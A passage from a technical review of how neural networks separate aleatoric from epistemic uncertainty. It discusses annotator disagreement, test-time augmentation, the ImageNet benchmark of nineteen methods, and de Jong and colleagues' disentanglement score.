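They disagree with Kahl and colleagues about the stochastic network. They argue that nobody has formally justified applying the entropy split to a model with no epistemic part, and in their experiments, swapping the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" labels did not produce a meaningful split either. The lung figures above support this view, since the number labelled epistemic matched disagreement among the radiologists better than the number labelled aleatoric.

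There is also less evidence that separating the estimates helps with choosing images to label. In *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021), Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues chose images by total entropy, and their networks learned more slowly than with random choice. On lung scans, the method kept selecting images on which the radiologists disagreed, so the new labels were inconsistent. Choosing by an epistemic estimate ought to avoid such images. When Kahl and colleagues tried this on the street images with an ensemble, the gain in Dice score was 1.8 percentage points larger than with random choice, but the standard deviation over three runs was also 1.8.

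### The dispute over test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation runs one trained network on several altered copies of a test image, made for example by flipping it or adding noise, and compares the results after undoing the flips. This takes less compute than training an ensemble, but researchers disagreed about which kind of uncertainty it estimates.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, argued that a scan is one of many images the scanner could have produced of the same organ, with different positions and noise. The spread of results over augmented copies of the scan would then reflect chance in how the image was produced. Hu and colleagues considered a similar claim by Ayhan and Berens but wrote that the method appeared to compute epistemic uncertainty.

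Kahl and colleagues argue that disagreement among copies of an image reflects epistemic uncertainty. The network sees the same kinds of flips and noise in training, so a perfectly trained network gives the same output for all copies of a training image. If copies of a new image get different outputs, the image must differ from the training set in some way. Adding it to the training set would remove the disagreement by teaching the network to treat its copies alike. The test also supports the epistemic interpretation, since disagreement among copies identified the real streets with an AUROC of 0.93 or 0.94, slightly better than the ensemble, while its correlation with the label ambiguity there was −0.16.

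Part of the dispute comes from the formulas. Wang and colleagues reduced each output to one definite label per pixel and took the entropy of the label counts. If 15 of 20 copies give "tumour" and five give "background", the result is 0.562 nats. A definite label has zero entropy, so the entropy split would give an average entropy of zero and count the entire 0.562 as disagreement, which is classed as epistemic under that split. Wang and colleagues called this result aleatoric, but they called it epistemic when they used the same formula for Monte Carlo dropout.

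The scanner argument still partly holds for borderline pixels. If a little noise can change a pixel's predicted label, predictions for that pixel will differ across copies of even a familiar image. This may explain the correlation of 0.38 between differences across copies and disagreement among radiologists on the texture split of the lung data.

### What annotator disagreement measures

All of these correlations treat annotator disagreement as the true ambiguity of the image. Tests on relabelled ImageNet photographs do the same, as does *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) for facial expressions. This assumes that people disagree because the image lacks information.

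In the lung data, each radiologist could see the others' anonymized outlines and revise their own, according to Czolbe and colleagues, so the recorded disagreement is what remained after consultation. Even then, in image patches where at least one radiologist had marked something, half of the annotations on average were blank. The radiologists disagreed most about whether there was a nodule at all. Christensen and colleagues kept the cases where this was disputed, and these cases dominate the disagreement in their lung data. Kahl and colleagues excluded them by requiring four outlines. The two studies took their images from the same collection, but their references cover different kinds of disagreement.

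Four annotators also provide only a coarse reference. If one radiologist in ten would include a given pixel, there is a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) that none of the four includes it, in which case the reference for that pixel is zero.

Road scenes show more clearly why people disagree. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) examines pedestrian labels and distinguishes causes in the image from causes in the instructions, with plain mistakes as a further source of bad labels. A person may be too distant, blurred or hidden to recognize, or may be perfectly visible but fall between two definitions. Under a common rule, anyone on a bicycle is a "rider" unless at least one foot is on the ground, which makes them a "pedestrian". If a parked car hides the feet of a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, the rule and the blocked view together cause the disagreement. More detailed instructions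 settle some of these cases, but annotators forget parts of a long guide and make more errors.

More training data of the same kind would not remove any of this disagreement, so by the usual definition it is all aleatoric. But the remedies differ: a second camera might reveal the feet, while only a new labeling rule can settle what to call a cyclist who is leaning on a lamp post. If a network learned its aleatoric estimate from these labels, an engineer could not tell from that estimate which remedy was needed.

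To measure ambiguity, Schwirten and colleagues consider the question whether a figure is a human being, with "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as possible answers. For $n$ answers, of which $n_?$ are "can't tell", the ambiguity is

$$\alpha=1-\Big(1-\frac{n_?}{n}\Big)\cdot 2\,\Big|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n-n_?}-\frac{1}{2}\Big|$$

and it is 1 if nobody gives a definite answer. Six "yes", two "no" and two "can't tell" give $1-0.8\cdot 0.5=0.6$. In EuroCity Persons, a set of street images from European cities, high ambiguity went together with heavy occlusion. This supports the view that missing information causes much of the disagreement, at least for a question as simple as this one.

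The evidence is indirect because Schwirten and colleagues used a model trained on this dataset to estimate how annotators would respond, rather than collecting the answers. Using such scores to check another network's aleatoric estimate would mean comparing one model's output with another's. Schwirten and one co-author also work for Quality Match, an annotation company.

They also trained a pedestrian detector without the most ambiguous figures, those with $\alpha$ of 0.65 or more. It made fewer false detections and did better overall, but it did worse on heavily occluded people because the filtering had removed a large share of them. Ambiguous labels therefore still carry information that a detector can use.

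Mistakes are harder to separate out. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a picture in which one of five annotators swapped the labels of a pedestrian and a bicycle, evidently by mistake. It attributes most four-to-one splits to error, and contrasts them with "soft" disagreements over hard cases, such as a car that three people called grey and two called unknown. The reference variance does not distinguish the two. A four-to-one slip has a variance of 0.16, two thirds of the 0.24 for a real three-to-two split. But discarding every lone vote would be unsafe, because the annotator who disagrees is sometimes the only one who looked closely.

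The amount of disagreement also depends on the question. A pedestrian can be easy to recognize as a person even when it is unclear whether they are about to step into the road. For the driving dataset *PSI* (2021), 74 people judged, frame by frame, whether pedestrians intended to cross. Disagreement exceeded 50% at some point in more than 30% of the cases, although it averaged below 20% in over 58% of them.

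Finally, annotators can agree even when the image lacks the relevant information. If a van completely hides a pedestrian, every annotator will label those pixels as van. The reference variance is then zero where a driver would most want a warning, and a network that reported high aleatoric uncertainty there would score worse.

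## The ImageNet benchmark: two estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on whole photographs, again using annotator disagreement as the reference for ambiguity. They concluded that no existing method gives two estimates that measure different things. Few people dispute their numbers, but people disagree about what a high correlation between two estimates proves.

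### Nineteen methods, two datasets

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods to compare them on equal terms. They ran eighteen on ImageNet, because the other had memory and stability problems at that scale. They started each method from the same ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and trained it for another 50 passes through the data. They repeated this with five random seeds. On CIFAR-10 they used a different network and trained it from scratch.

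The entropy split requires several lists of class probabilities for each image, or a distribution over such lists, and twelve of the nineteen methods produce one or the other. These twelve include deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the shallow ensemble (one network with several output layers), and SWAG, which uses weights saved at intervals late in training to estimate what other weights are plausible. The other seven methods give a single list of probabilities, some with a separate uncertainty score.

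On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them, and de Jong and colleagues report a lowest value of 0.88.

If the two estimates are jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.78 means that they rank two random images in opposite orders about 21% of the time. At 0.99 this falls to 4%, while two unrelated estimates would disagree half the time. A machine that asks a human when the epistemic estimate is high, and takes a new picture when the aleatoric estimate is high, would therefore mostly do both for the same images.

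The correlations stayed high when Mucsányi and colleagues changed the formula, either by measuring disagreement as the variance of the probabilities or by using a decomposition based on a different measure of distance between predictions. They also corrupted the test images to see whether more epistemic uncertainty would make the estimates less correlated. On ImageNet the correlations fell only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation rose for the shallow ensemble, which had the least correlated estimates.

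### Finding corrupted images

The shift test used ImageNet-C, a set of artificial corruptions, such as compression artefacts, at five levels of severity. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary images and images corrupted at severity two, which lowers accuracy by 27%, and used AUROC to measure how well each method told the two apart. For methods that output several lists of probabilities, they tried up to fourteen ways of reducing the lists to one number and kept the best.

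The winner was the Mahalanobis method, which does not use disagreement at all. It takes the internal features $z$ that a layer of the network computes for an image and measures how far they lie from those of the nearest class:

$$d=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much features vary, individually and together, within a class. The formula measures deviations relative to the usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, being off by 5 adds 25 to the distance for the first feature and 0.25 for the second.

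The method computes this distance in several layers, after altering the image slightly to sharpen the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It uses a set of ordinary and corrupted images to learn how much weight to give each layer. In the benchmark, the corrupted images came from ImageNet-C at severity two, so this method, unlike the other methods, was trained on the same corruptions used in the test.

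The deep and shallow ensembles overtook the Mahalanobis method at severity three. At severities four and five, it did worse than an ordinary classifier, although heavier corruption should be easier to detect and every other method improved steadily. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that its tuning did not carry over to stronger corruptions. Results from a related method, deep deterministic uncertainty, support this explanation. That method also compares an image's features with those of the training classes, but it is trained without corrupted images, and it came last at severity two with an AUROC of 0.675. The two methods differ in other details, but measuring distance in feature space evidently doesn't guarantee good shift detection, and tuning on known corruptions probably accounts for much of the Mahalanobis method's lead.

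This matters for cars because engineers can collect examples of fog and lens dirt in advance, but not of conditions they failed to think of. A detector tuned on the collected examples may be very useful, but its score on them is weak evidence of how well it will detect unforeseen conditions.

### Finding ambiguous images

Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-ReaL for the ambiguity test, in which several annotators relabelled ImageNet's validation images. They treated the entropy of each image's labels as its true aleatoric uncertainty.

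Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this entropy. Ties between images keep the best possible value below 1, but nobody knows how far below. Scores this close together give little reason to prefer one method to another. On this test, the methods' ranking on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of only 0.08 with their ranking on ImageNet, which is a reason for caution about all the CIFAR-10 experiments in this field.

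The Mahalanobis distance did not correlate with the annotators' entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues count this as a strength, because an epistemic estimate should ignore ambiguity. They paired it with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, which tracks ambiguity about as well as anything else in the benchmark, and the two had a rank correlation of only 0.15. For future work, they recommend building each estimate separately, for its own task, instead of deriving both from one set of predictions.

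Uncertainty estimates do better on the benchmark when a task needs only one number. Most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of the ordinary classifier at predicting which answers were wrong. On ImageNet, they predicted errors almost as well under the heaviest corruptions, which pushed accuracy below 25%, as on uncorrupted images. On CIFAR-10, their predictions got worse as accuracy fell. The Mahalanobis distance was the exception, predicting errors poorly on both ordinary and corrupted images.

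### How much correlation is innocent?

De Jong and colleagues object that a correlation between the estimates does not show that a method has failed. Let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be an image's true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and suppose that a good method estimates each of them up to scale and some random error:

$$u_a=\alpha U_a+\varepsilon_a,\qquad u_e=\beta U_e+\varepsilon_e$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true uncertainties, then

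$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_a,u_e)=\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_a,U_e)$$

If ambiguous images also tend to be unfamiliar, a good method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates must correlate. A useless method that reports total uncertainty under both names would also give correlated estimates, so we can't tell the two methods apart by the correlation alone. De Jong and colleagues say that on complex datasets such as ImageNet, a high correlation is a sign of a well-calibrated model.

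The proof is correct, but it doesn't support that last step. Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of the estimates gives

$$\rho(u_a,u_e)=\rho(U_a,U_e)\cdot\rho(u_a,U_a)\cdot\rho(u_e,U_e)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The last two factors say how well each estimate follows its own target, and neither can exceed 1. Under the assumptions of the proof, then, good estimates never correlate more strongly than the true uncertainties do. If the true correlation is 0.45 and each estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with its target, the estimates should have a correlation of about 0.36. A value of 0.78 would be innocent only if the true uncertainties had a correlation of at least 0.78 themselves, and 0.99 would require them to be practically the same quantity. The benchmark used rank correlations, for which the formula is only approximate, but the approximation is unlikely to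 matter at 0.99.

The correlation between the true uncertainties is therefore crucial, but nobody can observe it directly in photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues had already tried to estimate it. They point out that ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network is trained on fewer of them and should also have more epistemic uncertainty about them. To see how much correlation this makes unavoidable, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of the annotators' labels and correlated that with each method's epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 maximum came from SWAG, whose two estimates had a correlation above 0.99.

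The gap is large, but 0.45 is a poor measure of the unavoidable part of the correlation, for two reasons that bias it in opposite directions. The first is that only one side of the comparison is a reference, while the other is still the networks' own disagreement, the estimate being tested. If that disagreement wrongly responds to ambiguity, the true correlation is lower than 0.45.

The second reason is noise in the labels. Suppose the annotators' entropy has a correlation of only 0.5 with an image's real ambiguity. By the same multiplication as above, an epistemic estimate that had a correlation of 0.9 with real ambiguity would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the labels. In the ambiguity test, estimates of every kind had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with these labels, so an epistemic estimate at 0.45 tracks ambiguity about as well as any estimate tested. We can't tell from that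 figure alone whether the uncertainties are truly correlated or the estimates are entangled.

Some algebra gives a reason to think that the true correlation is modest. Ambiguity might create epistemic uncertainty directly, since noisy labels teach a network less. But take an ideal learner that has seen $n$ labels for one kind of image, a share $p$ of them "car" and the rest "van". The variance of its belief about $p$ is roughly $p(1-p)/n$, which is indeed largest when the image is ambiguous. Mutual information, however, is approximately that variance divided by $2p(1-p)$, which leaves

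$$I\approx\frac{1}{2n}$$

whatever $p$ is. With 100 labels, the correct epistemic estimate is 0.005 nats for an even split and also for a split of nine to one. In this simple case it depends on how many examples the learner has seen and not on how much the labels vary. Real networks share what they learn across images, and the result grows with the number of plausible classes, so the ideal case proves nothing about ImageNet. It does suggest that rarity would have to do most of the work, and ambiguous images would have to be very consistently rare to produce a correlation of 0.9.

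Mucsányi and colleagues also point to the pair of estimates with a correlation of 0.15. If two estimates can perform well on their own tasks and hardly correlate, they reason, the dataset can't be what forces the other pairs above 0.78. This argument is weaker than it seems. A random number has no correlation with ambiguity either, and on ordinary images the Mahalanobis distance was a poor predictor of where the network would go wrong, which a measure of the network's ignorance should predict. The pair shows that one can detect known corruptions without reacting to ambiguity, but it doesn't show that one can estimate epistemic uncertainty that way.

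### Evidence that does not rest on correlation

In an appendix, Mucsányi and colleagues define success without reference to the correlation between the estimates. Each estimate should track its own kind of uncertainty and not the other kind. De Jong and colleagues propose nearly the same conditions but allow for correlation between the true uncertainties. The two groups therefore disagree less about the goal than about using the correlation between the estimates as a shortcut for checking it. Some of the benchmark's less prominent results give more direct evidence of whether the goal is met.

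One of them comes from testing each estimate on the task meant for the other. The epistemic estimates from the entropy split tracked the annotators' entropy notably well, and the aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images. A true correlation between the uncertainties could explain the first result, but it explains the second poorly, because the estimate designed for unfamiliar inputs should still be better at detecting them. The shallow ensemble shows the same weakness. With the most suitable formula, it was the best of the twelve methods at detecting corruption, but with the entropy split's formulas it was no better than an ordinary classifier.

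De Jong and colleagues reply that a network may have learned from its training images that compression artefacts go with uncertain labels, in which case its aleatoric estimate should rise on a compressed image. Corruption can also remove information. Mucsányi and colleagues implicitly accept this by relying on the annotators' labels only up to severity two, because people might label more heavily corrupted images differently. So the swapped tasks are only suggestive, since the corruptions may have raised both true uncertainties.

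A small experiment on CIFAR-10 avoids these difficulties. Mucsányi and colleagues trained the twelve methods on 10%, 50% and 100% of the data and averaged the estimates over the same test images. For the deep ensemble, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.161 to 0.037 between the smallest and the largest training set, as it should. But the aleatoric estimate also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, although the test images were no less ambiguous. Most of the other methods behaved similarly. Because the experiment doesn't depend on annotators or corruptions, it is better evidence of entanglement than the correlations, although it counts only against the aleatoric estimate. De Jong and colleagues likewise conclude from their own experiments that an ImageNet ensemble's epistemic estimate can pass while its aleatoric estimate fails.

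### Pretraining and arithmetic

De Jong and colleagues also suspect that pretraining affected the benchmark's results. On ImageNet, the five members of the deep ensemble all started from the same trained ResNet-50 rather than from separate random weights, so they may have stayed too similar for their predictions to differ much. This suspicion is reasonable, and it limits how far the ImageNet figures apply to independently initialized networks. But the CIFAR-10 networks started from scratch and their estimates were, if anything, more correlated, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

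Mucsányi and colleagues think the two estimates rise and fall together because both are computed from the same outputs. In their study of the entropy split, Christensen and colleagues show that part of the coupling is arithmetic. Suppose five networks each choose between two classes with complete certainty. The aleatoric estimate is then zero, so the total is all epistemic. It can only be 0 nats if the networks agree, 0.500 if they split four to one, or 0.673 if they split three to two. A small epistemic estimate, such as 0.1, requires at least one network to be less than certain, which also raises the aleatoric estimate.

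With $N$ networks, these gaps occur only where the aleatoric estimate is below $\ln 2/N$, or 0.139 nats for five. Christensen and colleagues have proved that their description of the gaps is complete for two classes, and simulations support it for more. Many images fall in this range when the networks are confident. Even so, arithmetic is probably a minor cause of the entanglement. Larger ensembles have smaller gaps, but Christensen and colleagues saw no clear trend in entanglement when they added networks. They judged entanglement by whether the aleatoric estimate detected unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic one did.

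### Later tests

High correlations between the two estimates also appear outside photography. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports that they were typical of the models that estimated both uncertainties, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one Bayesian network. But the true correlation is also unknown for wildfires, and it could well be substantial.

Two researchers who worked on the benchmark have since interpreted its results differently in later papers. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the estimates are nearly perfectly correlated and so capture the same uncertainty in practice. This is fair for the methods with correlations near 0.99 but too strong for those near 0.78.

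Mucsányi took part in a study that qualifies the benchmark's findings. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which the true uncertainties are known. They kept the inputs of 13 real tables of data and replaced the values to be predicted with the output of a randomly drawn function plus noise of a known size. Because they knew how they had drawn the function, they could calculate which other functions were still plausible given the training data. The spread of those functions at a given input is its true epistemic uncertainty, in one common definition, and the variance of the noise is its true aleatoric uncertainty.

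The true uncertainties had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Some correlation is expected, because noisier measurements reveal less about a function. The average of $n$ measurements with noise variance $s^2$ has a variance of $s^2/n$, so doubling the noise variance doubles the uncertainty about the true value. This direct effect of noise nearly cancels out of mutual information in the two-class example above, but it remains when uncertainty is measured by variance.

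Wizgall and colleagues then subtracted the true correlation from the correlation of each method's estimates and called the difference excess entanglement. They did this for more than one definition of epistemic uncertainty. The stricter one in the table adds the squared gap between the method's prediction and the average of the plausible functions, so a badly fitted model has high epistemic uncertainty even when its runs agree.

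| Method | Correlation of the estimates | Excess, spread of plausible functions | Excess, spread plus prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| NGBoost-NIG (decision trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

By the first definition, the deep ensemble's two estimates were slightly less correlated with each other than the true values were. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, at least by this definition, excess entanglement is less severe than it had appeared on the benchmark.

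Apart from NGBoost-NIG, the methods in their list had correlations between 0.33 and 0.57 before any subtraction, so most of the improvement over ImageNet does not come from allowing for the true correlation. These are regression tasks with at most 21 inputs, where a network can estimate the noise through a separate output, whereas the entropy split computes both estimates from the same class probabilities. Subtracting 0.42 from the ImageNet correlations leaves 0.36 to 0.57, which is close to the worst case in the table. This calculation is crude, since the true correlation may differ for photographs, but it gives no reason to think that true correlation explains most of the ImageNet result.

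A low excess also doesn't prove that the estimates are good. The two methods that followed the true uncertainties best, both based on Gaussian processes (a statistical model of random functions), had small positive excesses of 0.04 and 0.09 by the first definition. The deep ensemble had a negative excess but followed the true uncertainties less well.

Wizgall and colleagues also tested the benchmark's assumption that detecting a shift is a fair test of an epistemic estimate. They trained models on white wines and tested how well they detected red ones. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, and the Mahalanobis distance, here applied to the raw measurements, detected them with an AUROC of 0.98. The two Gaussian process methods did equally well. Then they kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The distance fell to 0.54, as expected, since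 the selection had removed the difference it measures. More tellingly, the two Gaussian process methods fell to 0.53 and 0.55, while the deep ensemble did best with 0.67. The wines were still easy to tell apart, since a classifier trained on both colours reached 0.95. The benchmark might therefore have ranked epistemic estimates differently if it had used a different shift.

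## Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

Wizgall and colleagues could calculate the true uncertainties because they had designed the tasks. Nobody knows the true uncertainties for photographs, but an experimenter can change one kind and see how both estimates change. Removing training images should raise epistemic uncertainty without affecting aleatoric uncertainty, and scrambling labels should do the reverse. De Jong and colleagues built a test from these two manipulations.

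In an earlier study, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) extended Kendall and Gal's logit variances from Monte Carlo dropout to three other methods. They tested the methods on an artificial curve and on photographs of faces that ten people had each labelled with an emotion. The aleatoric estimate is supposed to describe the data, so they expected it to stay the same whichever method they used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but it changed. Flipout, which learns a bell curve for each weight and draws new weights for every run, gave almost no epistemic uncertainty, even on wrong answers. Deep ensembles did best overall. However, the comparison on faces relied mostly on the five most ambiguous test images, and the experimenters controlled neither kind of uncertainty.

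### Fewer images, then wrong labels

In the data experiment, de Jong and colleagues trained networks on seven subsets of a dataset, ranging from 1% to 100% of the data. The test images stayed the same, and so did their true aleatoric uncertainty. As the training set grows, the epistemic estimate should fall and the aleatoric estimate should stay flat.

The noise experiment used all the training images but shuffled the labels on 0% to 100% of them, in steps of 10%. As that percentage increases, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay flat.

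Each estimate therefore has to follow its own kind of uncertainty, which de Jong and colleagues call consistency, and ignore the other kind, which they call orthogonality. They argue that earlier evaluations looked almost only at consistency, and they prove that this isn't enough. Suppose an engineer calculates the total uncertainty, $T=U_a+U_e$, and reports it under both names. Its covariance with the true aleatoric uncertainty is

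$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,U_a)=\mathrm{Var}(U_a)+\mathrm{Cov}(U_a,U_e)$$

which is positive unless the two uncertainties strongly oppose each other. The same holds with the roles swapped. Total uncertainty rises when data is removed and also when labels are shuffled, so it passes both consistency checks without separating anything. Only the orthogonality checks reveal the problem.

### The score

Since the true uncertainties are unknown, de Jong and colleagues use accuracy in their place. When accuracy falls in the data experiment, they take this as a rise in epistemic uncertainty, and when it falls in the noise experiment, as a rise in aleatoric uncertainty. They average each estimate over the test images at every setting and calculate its Pearson correlation $r$ with the negative of accuracy. Their score, the uncertainty disentanglement error, is

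$$E=\frac{1}{4}\Big(|r_{\text{noise}}(u_a)-1|+|r_{\text{data}}(u_e)-1|+|r_{\text{data}}(u_a)|+|r_{\text{noise}}(u_e)|\Big)$$

where $u_a$ is the aleatoric estimate and $u_e$ the epistemic one. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. The table gives the four deviations for three deep ensembles, all using the entropy split.

| Deviation from the ideal | ImageNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
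|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate should follow noise | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Epistemic estimate should follow lack of data | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.266 |
| Aleatoric estimate should ignore lack of data | 0.947 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Epistemic estimate should ignore noise | 0.015 | 0.312 | 0.985 |
| Score (average) | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

For ImageNet, the deviations add up to 0.989, and a quarter of that is about 0.25. The epistemic estimate did nearly everything the test requires. The aleatoric estimate followed the noise almost perfectly but also changed with the amount of data, so it failed the orthogonality requirement. One sentence in the paper's main text mistakenly credits the aleatoric estimate with orthogonality only, but the table, the abstract and the appendix all contradict it.

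The four terms of the score are much more informative than their average, because very different pairs of estimates can have the same average. Total uncertainty reported under both names would score 0.5 if it tracked accuracy perfectly, because it would pass both consistency checks and fail both orthogonality checks. A pair of estimates with no correlation to accuracy would also score 0.5, for the opposite reason. A perfect epistemic estimate paired with total uncertainty under the name "aleatoric" would score 0.25, almost exactly the ImageNet result.

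The ImageNet figures also rest on little data. Training at that scale takes a lot of compute, so de Jong and colleagues used one run, three networks, four dataset sizes and four noise levels. With four points, an estimate that varied at random, following a bell curve, would be equally likely to have any correlation between −1 and 1, and about one time in twenty the correlation would be at least 0.947 or at most −0.947. On CIFAR-10, they found that using four settings instead of ten changed the score by only about 0.05.

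The aleatoric failure is probably real, because it recurred for deep ensembles on all four smaller datasets: CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wines, and recordings of brain activity. On each, the correlation that should have been zero had an absolute value of at least 0.76. The epistemic success is less certain. The ensemble's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.015 with the noise on ImageNet, but between 0.31 and 0.93 on the four smaller datasets.

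The entropy split still did better than logit variances, with a lower score in 15 of 16 combinations of method and dataset. (The paper reports all 16, but its table has one exception.) Averaged over the four datasets, the logit-variance scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, no better than reporting total uncertainty twice.

### Which way the aleatoric estimate moves

The score uses the absolute value of a correlation, which hides a disagreement between studies. When de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 from scratch, its aleatoric estimate rose as they added data. The estimate fell in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues and in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), where Wimmer, Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10. Their aleatoric estimate dropped from 0.710 to 0.048, on a scale with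 a maximum of 1.

The training schedule may explain much of this. De Jong and colleagues gave smaller training sets proportionally more passes, so that every network received about the same amount of training. With 1% of CIFAR-10, the network made 10,000 passes over 500 images. A network trained on the same image so often can memorize its label, and may then be confident about other images too, which gives a low aleatoric estimate. Wimmer and colleagues allowed at most 200 passes and stopped early if results on held-out images no longer improved, so their networks had much less opportunity to become confident on a small training set.

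De Jong and colleagues show the second effect on a toy problem with two inputs. With the number of passes fixed at 100, networks with little data learned an overly simple boundary between the classes and had a higher aleatoric estimate. They regard this as underfitting and adjusted the schedule to avoid it. The two CIFAR-10 studies also used very different networks, so the schedule may not fully explain why their results differ. But if the schedule can reverse the direction in which the aleatoric estimate changes, some intermediate schedule might keep the estimate flat, and the network would pass the check by chance.

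*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two estimates jointly, reports a more encouraging result. With more data, the epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets for one version of the method and on five for another. The aleatoric estimate usually had no systematic tendency to fall, but this doesn't rule out a rise, which is the failure de Jong and colleagues found.

### Pretrained networks

The pretrained ensemble in the table scored 0.545, worse than reporting total uncertainty twice. Its three networks all started from the same ImageNet weights and then trained for 50 more passes on CIFAR-10. Their epistemic estimates were very small. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose when data was scarce and when labels were noisy, so de Jong and colleagues describe the two as almost fully conflated.

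The paper's table gives 0.985 as the epistemic estimate's correlation with noise, but its text gives the same number as the aleatoric estimate's correlation with lack of data. Swapping the two correlations would not change the score. For the ensemble trained from scratch, the correlations in the appendix produce the 0.332 in the table above, but the paper's main comparison lists 0.415 for what appears to be the same ensemble. The pretrained ensemble is worse whichever figure is used.

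The effect of pretraining on the gap is harder to determine because the two ensembles also differed in the number and design of their networks. The ensemble trained from scratch had ten small networks with three convolutional layers each, while the pretrained one had three much deeper networks.

An independent experiment supports this. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, replaced between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random. They divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate. When they trained the whole network on the task, this ratio was never above 0.04 for mutual information, so if the aleatoric estimate doubled, the epistemic estimate changed by at most 4%. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a new final part, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83.

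Toure and Stephens also used a different network in each case, so the same doubt applies. Like de Jong and colleagues, they suspect that pretraining accounts for much of the entanglement in the ImageNet benchmark, though it can't explain that benchmark's CIFAR-10 results. Engineers often start from pretrained weights, so good results from networks trained from scratch may not carry over to their networks.

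### What the test takes for granted

Using accuracy in place of uncertainty assumes that the two are linearly related. De Jong and colleagues justify this by assuming that the networks are well calibrated. They acknowledge that uncertainty measures with a different relationship to accuracy may need a different version of the score, such as one based on rank correlations.

A more doubtful assumption is that shuffled labels leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. De Jong and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty in their appendix as the gap between the model and the true function. Noisy labels make that function harder to learn, so by this definition the gap should usually grow. Wimmer and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat in their noise experiments. If they are right, a good estimate of it should rise slightly with the noise, and the test would penalize the estimate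 for that.

The penalty could be severe, because a correlation ignores the size of a change. If accuracy falls in equal steps while the epistemic estimate goes from 0.100 to 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103, the correlation is 1 and the estimate fails completely. If the estimate goes from 0.1 to 0.3, stays there and returns to 0.1, the correlation is 0 and the estimate passes. An epistemic estimate close to zero can also get a perfect consistency score if it changes in the right direction. This may be why Flipout had the best average score in the comparison, 0.363 against 0.434 for deep ensembles, although Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had advised against using it. The later study also applied Flipout only near the end of the network, which may have helped. The paper's text names deep ensembles as the best method, even though Flipout's average score is better.

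The test also uses averages over whole datasets. If shuffling labels raised the epistemic estimate by 0.05 on half the images and lowered it by 0.05 on the rest, the average would not change. De Jong and colleagues say that a good score is necessary for separating the uncertainties of single images but may not be sufficient.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, swapped the labels of up to half the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10's training set. The average aleatoric estimate rose and the average epistemic estimate stayed roughly constant, as the test requires. But within each test set, images with a higher aleatoric estimate still tended to have a higher epistemic one, and the amount of label noise hardly changed this relationship. They conclude that the link is built into the model's estimates. Even if some of it is legitimate, it still affects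 a machine that has to choose a remedy for a single image.

Finally, the score doesn't cover unfamiliar objects. De Jong and colleagues tested these separately by leaving one class at a time out of the training data and using each estimate to detect it. With the entropy split, the deep ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.689 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.701 for the epistemic one. They left this test out of the score because they suspect that the network maps familiar and unfamiliar images to the same internal features, in which case no way of splitting the uncertainty would help. That is a fair reason when the aim is to compare formulas. But a car that meets an unknown vehicle has the problem whether the features or the formula caused it, so the epistemic estimate's success on ImageNet is not evidence that it would warn of such a vehicle.

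### The ceiling in the entropy split
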